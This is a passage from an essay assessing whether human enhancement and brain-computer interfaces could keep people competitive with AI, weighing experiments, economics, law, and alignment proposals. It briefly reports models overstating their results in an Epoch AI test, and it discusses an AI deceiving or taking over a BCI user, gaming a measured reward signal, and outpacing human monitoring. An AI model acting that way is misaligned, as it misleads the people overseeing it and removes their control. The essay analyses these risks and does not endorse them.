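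Two years later, the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the exercise for generative AI, which writes text or makes images. For *AutoAnalysis*, they had AI agents search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers, and checked small samples themselves. The October 2026 version contains 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI beat people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, an average team outscores about 70% of unaided people. But only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in those, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

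In a medical trial, Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) tested 50 doctors on difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with their usual reference works scored 74%. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the doctors, even though GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

The average is only a rough guide. Results varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers, whom many researchers recruit as participants, gained less from AI than other people did. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams. It measures them against whichever scored higher in that experiment, the person or the AI system, and when the two are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. On the other hand, the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which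 take time to appear, so most of the AI systems in it were probably weaker than those of late 2026. If teams lose most when the AI system is ahead, they should lose more with newer systems.

Teams did better when the person and the AI system did separate parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, but it fits the case of the airport officer, who could do harm by reviewing every result from a good face scanner. Dividing the work helps only while the machine is still bad at the person's part.

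The participants in these experiments used screens, so the results don't rule out a benefit from implants. But the doctors struggled to recognize when GPT-4 was right and they were wrong, and a faster connection than typing wouldn't have solved that problem.

Competition also removes people more slowly if companies can't tell which arrangement works best. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, but a manager who relies on impressions might still keep a useless reviewer for years, or dismiss a good one too soon.

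### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

Mathematicians now have examples of AI working almost alone. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, most with a single prompt. People chose the problems and the model did nearly everything else. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, so software can also do much of a human referee's job on those papers. OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

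The model made some progress on only about 9% of the problems. A mathematician who cares about one particular problem would be foolish to rely on those odds, but a company that wants as many theorems as possible can accept 3,600 failures because they use only computing time and don't harm anyone's career.

The best case for hybrids in 2026 comes from work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up" and reach infinite speed. In September OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. On 20 November the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force, according to Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*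 (November 2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI but ran the project themselves.

A person may have contributed even to the first proof. Buckmaster told Live Science, in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, 10,000 agents still needed a human idea to get started. Either way, a hybrid got further ten weeks later. Nobody has tested whether the agents would have solved the harder version by themselves, given the same time and computing power. So the episode shows that a good hybrid could lead the field in November 2026, but not that the hybrid needed its human part.

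People have a clearer advantage in AI research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a company that believed them would have made a bad decision. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

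This test sets a high standard, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already worked. Most human researchers would probably also fail to invent that method on demand, and a fairer comparison would give some of them the same goal and budget. Still, the result fits METR's findings about the limits of what AI could contribute on its own at Anthropic. For now, competition is keeping the best human researchers at AI companies, because a company that dismissed them would fall behind.

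They work at keyboards, though, and what the two models lacked was good ideas and honest evaluation, not a faster link to a person.

### Does comparative advantage protect people?

Economists have a standard answer to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to trade. In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because the gains depend on what other goods each country gives up to make a given one.

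Suppose an AI server can write 100 legal briefs or conduct 20 client interviews in an hour, while a person can write one brief or conduct one interview. The server is faster at both, but an interview takes it as long as five briefs and takes the person only as long as one. If the person conducts an interview in exchange for three briefs, both benefit. The person gets three briefs for an hour's work instead of one, and the server saves the time it would take to write two briefs.

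By Ricardo's argument, a deal exists, but it may not pay the person enough to live on. If the server rents for $2 an hour and can do an interview in three minutes, its owner will never pay a person more than 10 cents for one. A person who does one interview an hour therefore earns at most 10 cents an hour. An implant that let them do two would raise that to 20 cents. The owner won't hire them even at these rates if briefing them and checking their work takes the server more than three minutes.

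The reply is much stronger if computing power is scarce. If demand pushed the server's rent to $1,000 an hour, an interview would be worth up to $50, which is a decent wage. So anyone who relies on comparative advantage has to argue that demand for AI will exceed the supply of chips and electricity for a long time, even as companies expand both as fast as they can. They also have to explain how people would afford the things that AI systems need too, since an electricity shortage that made the server expensive would also make houses expensive to heat.

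Comparative advantage could therefore keep people employed, perhaps comfortably, as long as those conditions last. It wouldn't make them as capable as the server, which in this example does both jobs better.

### Laws, liability and customers

A law can keep a person in a process no matter how good the machines are. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, gives people a right, with exceptions, to avoid purely automated decisions that have serious effects on them. If every insurer must have a person approve quotes, no insurer can gain an advantage by dropping that slow step.

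For this to work, the law has to bind every competitor that customers can reach, including foreign ones. The human decision also has to be real. An official who must approve 2,000 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, and will approve nearly all of them. An implant might let the official take in each case faster, but a company under pressure could then raise the quota to 4,000.

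Such laws also depend on a state that keeps responding to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments listen to citizens partly because they need them for taxes, labour and military service. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might go the same way. If it then supported its citizens with payments, it would hold the economic power that they once held over it. People without wages would badly need this redistribution, but they should secure their political rights before they come to depend on it.

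Liability gives companies a financial reason to keep human reviewers. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake that costs $1 million in one case out of 10,000, and a reviewer would catch half of these mistakes. The reviewer saves the company $50 a case on average, so paying them $20 a case makes sense. If the system improves to one such mistake in a million cases, even a perfect reviewer would save only $1 a case, and the company will dismiss them. Courts might even come to treat a doctor who overrules a better machine as negligent.

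Companies may also keep someone on mainly to take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a human operator who had little control over it. Such a job can survive competition even if the person holding it doesn't keep pace with AI.

Customers' preference for people looks more durable. Chess engines have been far stronger than any human for years, and people still play chess and pay to watch grandmasters. Tani reports that entries for the preliminaries of the correspondence championship rose by 23% in 2026, even though every game in the final was drawn. Many people will presumably go on wanting human teachers, priests and musicians for reasons that would hold even if machines did the work better.

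This protection requires customers who can tell a person from a machine and have money to spend. If only people care whether a person did the work, demand for human work can't exceed what people have to spend. In the growth example, people's share of the economy falls from 50% to 17% in 20 years. They would still be much richer than before, so human musicians might do very well while having almost no influence on the economy's direction. The protection also doesn't extend to products such as missile defence systems, whose buyers won't care whether a person did the work.

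### Could everyone agree to keep people in?

Bostrom thought that preventing his scenarios would take a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. It could be a democratic world government and need not run everything, but it would need the power to change the rules under which everyone competes. In the growth example, an annual levy of 7.7% on the assets of AI systems without people would cut their growth from 30% to 20% and stop the hybrids' share from falling. If those assets doubled every year, the levy would have to be 40%.

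A single country could not impose such a levy for long, because companies would move elsewhere or lose to foreign rivals, so the main AI powers would all have to take part. They would also need a way to check that people were really making the decisions. This is harder than counting missiles, because an inspector can't easily tell whether someone considered a decision carefully or approved it automatically. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies which profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence the politicians who would have to agree. They propose ways to measure and slow the loss of human influence, but admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it.

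The agreement wouldn't have to be perfect. If holdouts began with 1% of the world economy and grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 20%, they would need 57 years to catch up, long enough for the others to notice and respond. If the holdouts instead doubled every year, they would catch up in nine years.

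## Is human enhancement useful even if it cannot keep pace?

Enhancement might still be worth having if humans fall behind, because people can help make AI safe without being as capable as later systems. In *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, Shulman (2023) estimated that enhancement could keep people level with general AI for only weeks or months, after which a human-AI hybrid would basically be an AI system. He argued that enhancement would therefore do most of its good before then, by helping people make "better initial decisions". His main example is aligning the first general AI.

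An early decision can matter long after the person who made it has fallen behind AI. Suppose a company has to decide in 2030 whether a new system is safe enough to run its research, and an enhanced engineer finds a fatal mistake in the safety case. Her work is useful even if AI is far cleverer than she is by 2031. But she needs to have had the enhancement long enough to become an expert with it, so an implant that reaches the market in 2038 would be too late. Her employer also has to listen to her.

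Shulman expected people to get little from the available enhancement methods before general AI arrived, and he thought genetic engineering mattered only to someone betting that AI would take decades. Events since 2023 support him, because no implant has yet raised a healthy person's reasoning above normal. Language models are the one powerful augmentation that safety researchers already have, but researchers need some reason to trust an AI system before they use it to check whether AI is safe.

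Shulman was more interested in using BCIs to verify honesty, which doesn't require making anyone cleverer. American and Chinese leaders might use mind-reading to check that they were telling each other the truth about an AI treaty. That would help with the kind of agreement needed to keep people in the economy. However, a sincere president may not know what a laboratory is doing and can't guarantee what her successor will do, so inspectors would still have to check the computers. Both governments would also have to trust the device.

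### Smarter people during a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares give enhancement a larger role. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that alignment is probably solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell whether they have solved it. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. Most sciences can survive such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the first serious mistake with superintelligence could kill everyone.

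Yudkowsky and Soares don't think researchers can hand the problem to an AI system. A system able to solve what the best humans can't would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer. Cleverer people would be safer because they would still have human brains and emotions. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want researchers one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. They hope such people would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Their example is Einstein, who got general relativity right by thinking hard about very little evidence.

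This plan requires many enhanced researchers with years or decades to work. Yudkowsky and Soares say it can't be carried out during an AI race, even if weaker AI systems speed up the biotechnology, so governments would have to stop frontier AI development first. They are also "very uncertain" that enhancement would succeed and recommend investing in other approaches too.

The table shows why the halt matters so much. In its hypothetical scenario, alignment needs 20 more years of research at today's pace, superintelligence is 10 years away at the same pace, and some form of enhancement arrives immediately. Where AI research also has to wait for computers, its speed grows only with the square root of researchers' productivity.

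| Who becomes more productive | Alignment solved in | Superintelligence in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 20 years | 10 years |
| Everyone, twofold | 10 years | 5 years |
| Everyone, twofold, but AI research waits for computers | 10 years | 7 years |
| Everyone, fourfold, with the same wait | 5 years | 5 years |
| Safety researchers only, twofold | 10 years | 10 years |
| Everyone, twofold, during a halt | 10 years | after the halt ends |

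Enhancing everyone equally would bring forward both superintelligence and the solution to alignment without changing which comes first. Without a halt, even the favourable cases produce only a tie, and no enhancement will arrive immediately. If enhancement took 15 years, as guessed in *We have to Upgrade*, superintelligence would arrive five years before it. During a halt that lasted until alignment was solved, 15 years of ordinary research would leave five years' worth of work, which enhanced researchers, working twice as fast, would finish in two and a half. The halt would then last 17.5 years instead of 20. Enhancement would matter much more if, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, today's researchers couldn't solve alignment at all.

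The number of enhanced people matters too. About 130 million children are born each year, and if ability follows a bell curve, roughly 4,100 of them are at least four standard deviations above average. If every family used embryo selection and their children gained 5.7 IQ points, there would be about 19,000. If only 1% of families did, the total would rise by about 150. So embryo selection could produce many more exceptional researchers even with a small gain per child, but only if a large part of the world used it.

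Benson-Tilsen wants even rarer people. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he argues that making AI safe probably requires solving philosophical problems that today's population can't solve in the few decades available, so he aims for seven standard deviations above average. He doesn't aim higher because changing the process that creates humans is risky, and going further would add danger without a clear need.

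Enhanced people might also help in ways other than research. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotech researchers and funders on the same website as Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, suggests that such people could design better treaties and institutions. They could also speed up medicine and other sciences, which would weaken the case for rushing to build AI. They might help to sustain the halt, but they can't be how it begins, because most of them would exist only after it had lasted for years.

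### Would cleverer people make better decisions?

niplav warns that AI developers are already very intelligent, yet if advanced AI threatens everyone, they are doing something they would reject on reflection. niplav calls the quality they lack wisdom. If BCIs raised intelligence but not wisdom, niplav would expect their wide use to do no good on balance, because they would help both safety researchers and AI developers.

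niplav allows that wisdom may not be a separate ability. Perhaps the developers simply haven't met the arguments about risk, or haven't found them convincing. In that case greater intelligence might help, because people could take in more information and work through the arguments faster.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen (posting as tsvibt, 2025) agrees that some people enhanced through human intelligence amplification (HIA) would work on making AI more capable. However, he thinks intelligence helps safety more. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, while surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Similarly, developers can build more powerful AI by trying things until something works, but people may get only one chance to make superintelligence safe, so it is more important to understand the problem beforehand.

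This is a good reason to expect enhancement to help safety more, as in the table's third row, but he doesn't estimate how much more. In the table, safety catches up only once enhancement is fourfold.

Benson-Tilsen also expects cleverer developers to find the danger more vivid. He compares the danger to a needle that has just been in someone with HIV. The virus is invisible, but people who understand infection are immediately afraid when the needle comes near them. If many people who were obviously cleverer than the developers said that AI was too dangerous to build, the developers would also find the warning harder to dismiss.

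These arguments assume that intelligent people will mostly come to agree with him about the danger. He concedes that very clever people can deceive themselves, especially about distant or abstract risks, but thinks self-deception is harder when the danger is concrete. AI developers also have money and careers at stake, and a cleverer person may be better at finding reasons to continue their work.

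He offers a more general argument, the reversal test. If making people less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger from AI, and today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the best one for reducing it, then making people more intelligent probably would. A sceptic can reject the first premise, because a less intelligent humanity might have taken centuries longer to invent AI. It would also have been worse at dealing with AI, and the reversal test doesn't show which effect is larger.

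Nobody has shown that any method of enhancement improves judgement. In the drug trial by Bowman and colleagues, volunteers on stimulants worked longer but did not find better answers. In METR's study, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. An implant could likewise raise its user's confidence more than their skill.

Researchers could test for this before giving enhanced people important decisions. Enhanced people and similar people without the enhancement could predict which of 200 planned experiments would succeed and say how sure they were. If the enhanced group solved harder puzzles but made no better predictions, it would lack the quality that Yudkowsky and Soares most want.

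### Accelerating the interfaces instead

Trent McConaghy, an entrepreneur who works on AI and blockchains, still hopes that people can compete. He calls his programme bci/acc, short for brain-computer interface accelerationism. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, recorded in early 2024, he put superintelligence three to ten years away. He thinks an AI system a thousand times more intelligent than people might respect people's rights about as much as people respect those of ants.

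McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a set of slides, rejects the main alternatives. He thinks a slowdown has "no actual brakes", and that humans are too gullible to keep a superintelligence in a cage. Giving everyone AI wouldn't stop it from overtaking them. He wants people to have hardware that can compete with the machines', and he prefers BCIs to uploading because uploading still needs major scientific discoveries. His plan has four stages:

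1. Companies sell devices that don't need surgery, such as glasses that track the eyes and headsets that read brain signals through the scalp. People use them to send silent messages, question a chatbot or replay recordings of what they have seen.
2. Customers want faster connections, so companies move on to implants, or to optogenetics, which alters neurons so that light can control them. Governments allow this because they fear AI, or smaller countries allow it first.
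3. Each user gets a silicon "co-brain" that starts out weaker than their own. The user constantly corrects it, and it gains power only as the connection improves.
4. The silicon part becomes far more powerful than the brain but still feels like part of the person. When the body dies, the person carries on without it.

The first stage is meant to answer the objection about time, since glasses can reach millions of people much sooner than brain surgery can. Rutt, the programme's host, doubted that anyone would wear a device on their face to send slow messages, and thought it would have to be about five times better than a phone. McConaghy agreed that it would need to be that much better at something, and hoped dozens of companies would look for what that could be. He said Stephen Hawking had typed his books using brain signals, but Hawking controlled his computer with his hand and later with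 a cheek muscle.

By December 2026, almost three years later, just over 30 people had joined Neuralink's trials. McConaghy wants at least millions of people to have fast interfaces. Even at Neuralink's target of 10,000 implants a year, it would take 100 years to implant one million people.

The third stage is a more thoughtful answer to the problem of control, because a person would begin by supervising something weaker than themselves. But it works only if the user's corrections keep up with the machine. If the silicon part became a thousand times more powerful while the user still made choices at about 10 bits per second, each unit of its computation would get a thousandth as much correction. McConaghy needs interfaces to raise people's information rate, but adding electrodes has so far mainly raised the capacity of the interface.

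Rutt pointed out that AI systems with no human component might still pull ahead of human-AI hybrids. McConaghy replied that hybrids could have a head start because humans initially control nearly all the world's resources, but he admitted that the outcome was an open question. People can also use their money and computers to build AI with no human component, and the leading AI companies already do.

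Rutt also suggested that a hostile superintelligence could use the interface to take over its user. McConaghy replied that if the silicon part is you, it makes no sense to say it could hack you, but he conceded that a system might only pretend to be part of the person. This is a serious weakness, because his plan depends on the user feeling that the machine is part of them, and a successful deception would feel the same to the user.

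The last stage gives up the biological brain altogether. McConaghy accepts this because he wants some of the minds that exist a century from now to have a history that goes back to humans. He could therefore count it as a success if some machines are descended from humans, even if nobody with a human brain keeps pace.

### Buterin's case for merging

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, supports merging humans with machines as part of a philosophy of defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) describes this as speeding up technologies that protect people, such as air filters and secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. He also wants to avoid giving more power to central authorities.

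On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described three bad futures: AI kills everyone, a totalitarian government uses it to take control, or people survive as pets with no say in what happens. He thinks superintelligent humans could avoid all three. He would start with AI systems that work as tools rather than independent agents. Developers would then use virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals, and BCIs to tighten the feedback between people and AI until the two formed one superintelligence.

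Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, asked whether someone designing the fastest way to fly from New York to London would build a machine around a bird. The bird would only slow it down, and he expected a brain to do the same to an AI system. Buterin answered that flight is easy to specify, whereas success in the human world depends on politics, deception and other social skills that people evolved for. He added that AI developers already build around the bird, because they train their models on human-made text and video.

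His second reply shows that human knowledge is useful to AI, but not that an AI system needs to include a living person. The point about social skills is better, since people may trust and negotiate with other people for a long time. But that would make a human partner useful mainly in dealing with other humans. Buterin conceded that competition might eventually favour systems without people, or even without consciousness, and said he could be "totally wrong" about the route.

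Wiblin also asked what was so bad about being looked after like a child. Buterin pointed to people who have made tens of millions of dollars and keep working. Wiblin thought such people were conspicuous but unusual, and that many others would be happy with a quiet life. If he is right, merger is a way to satisfy a minority's ambition, and most people would have little reason to take the risk.

In *d/acc*, Buterin says the most compelling criticism of his earlier writing is that accelerating good technologies won't be enough if superintelligence is only about six years away. In response, he would first make people legally liable for harm that their AI systems cause. He argues that putting much of this liability on users would push developers towards "mecha suits for the human mind" and away from AI that acts by itself. He would also consider liability for the owners of equipment that an AI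 system hijacks, to encourage them to secure it.

If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies approved their use every week. The approvals would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't use them to favour one company or country.

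A short pause might give people time to secure computers or negotiate a longer one, and Buterin thinks a year of "wartime mode" could be worth a century of complacency. But it wouldn't give people time to merge with AI, because surgeons would still have to wait years to learn whether implants were safe, however urgently everyone worked. Liability would also help less than he hopes, because the owner of an independent AI system that did its job without causing harm would pay no damages. Buterin notes that governments would probably exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

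### Could interfaces help with alignment?

A BCI could help align AI without making its user more intelligent. One of niplav's ideas is for an AI system to read how desirable a person finds the outcomes it proposes. Developers already collect people's preferences by asking them to compare answers, so a BCI would have to improve on that method.

A brain-computer interface wouldn't save much time for someone comparing two 300-word answers. Reading them takes about two minutes and pressing a key takes a second, so sending the choice directly from the brain would save less than 1% of the time. The brain signal might contain extra information, though. If the reader felt uneasy at one sentence but chose that answer anyway, the AI system could learn which sentence caused the unease.

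The system would then have to interpret the unease. Someone on a diet may want cake and also want not to eat it, and a strong signal of desire doesn't show which wish they endorse. An AI system that maximised one measured signal might also learn to produce that signal without giving the person what they valued.

Researchers could test whether neural data helps train AI by recording people's brain activity while they rate answers that are difficult to judge. A week later, the participants would reconsider each answer at length. If their brain signals predicted these later judgements better than their original ratings and written comments did, the signals would be a valuable addition to AI training. The experiment would need only a device that reads brain activity and would not require connecting anyone's brain to an AI system.

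Faster feedback looks less promising. If an AI agent produces 3,000 words of reasoning a minute and its supervisor reads 300, she can check a tenth of it. With a thousand such agents, she can check only 0.01%, and an implant that doubled her reading speed would raise that to 0.02%. Shulman likewise thinks the main bottleneck is how fast people think, not how fast they communicate.

Better recordings of living brains could also teach neuroscientists more about how people form values and make plans. niplav suggests this might help researchers understand artificial neural networks or bring whole brain emulation closer. The discoveries would give safety researchers new ideas, but AI developers could also use them to make their systems more capable.

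Shulman's objection to connecting people directly to advanced AI is harder to answer. A friendly system will understand what people mean when they speak, which makes a two-way brain interface less necessary. If nobody knows whether to trust the system, letting it read and write to a human brain is a terrible idea. An advocate can reasonably limit the proposal to read-only devices and to AI systems too weak to be dangerous, which would leave research on human values as the main benefit.

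After reviewing the arguments, niplav became about one and a half times as optimistic about BCI research as an aid to alignment, but still preferred other work. One alternative is interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. It doesn't require brain surgery, and its findings don't depend on how fast a model's supervisor communicates.

### Surveillance and unequal access

Devices that read the brain can greatly help patients. MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes how a paralysed monkey walked again in 2016 after researchers at the Swiss institute EPFL used software to turn its brain activity into commands for its leg. It also warns that careless use of AI in neural interfaces could make people "forfeit sovereignty over the mind".

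Governments could use such devices to entrench themselves. A dictator normally can't tell which officials are only pretending to be loyal, and opponents can plan in private. With reliable mind-reading, the police could find both groups before they acted. niplav cites a 2020 forum post that treats BCIs as a risk factor for permanent totalitarian rule. Shulman's treaty check would add to this danger, because a government could also use a device that detects a president's lies to test its citizens' loyalty.

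No device in 2026 comes close to this. Decoders still need a cooperative user to train them, and the imagined-speech decoder described by Kunz and colleagues got at least a quarter of the words wrong. But a popular headset could collect brain recordings from millions of people all day, which might help companies build decoders that need less cooperation.

McConaghy considers privacy the biggest obstacle to mass use of implants. He wants people to control their neural data with cryptographic keys, much as bitcoin owners control their coins, though he says hardly anyone has explored how this would work. Keys could protect people from thieves and perhaps from the company that made the device. They would do less against a government that could jail someone for refusing to unlock their data, or ban devices it couldn't monitor. People in such a country would need legal protection before the devices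 became common, which a dictator wouldn't provide.

Unequal access could be dangerous even without surveillance. Benson-Tilsen argues that widely available enhancement would help the majority restrain people who do dangerous things, including those recklessly building AI. But he warns that if only a few people had it, they might escape society's control. IQ predictions for embryos already cost thousands of dollars, so wide access would probably require governments or insurers to pay.

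Yudkowsky and Soares's plan could also concentrate power, because its enhanced researchers would eventually design a superintelligence. They accept that people have good reason to fear a power grab. They would choose people who were already visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly, and have them work in an institution with well-designed incentives. That seems sensible, but someone has to choose the researchers and run the institution, and enhancement might change the researchers' motives. niplav worries that newly enhanced people could become "drunk with power" or struggle to cope with what they discover.

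A BCI company could also supply its devices only to organisations working on alignment, another possibility niplav considers. This would keep AI developers from using the devices to move faster, as in the table's fifth row, but it would give a few private organisations an advantage over everyone else. Selling the devices to anyone would spread that advantage, but AI companies would probably be among the first customers.
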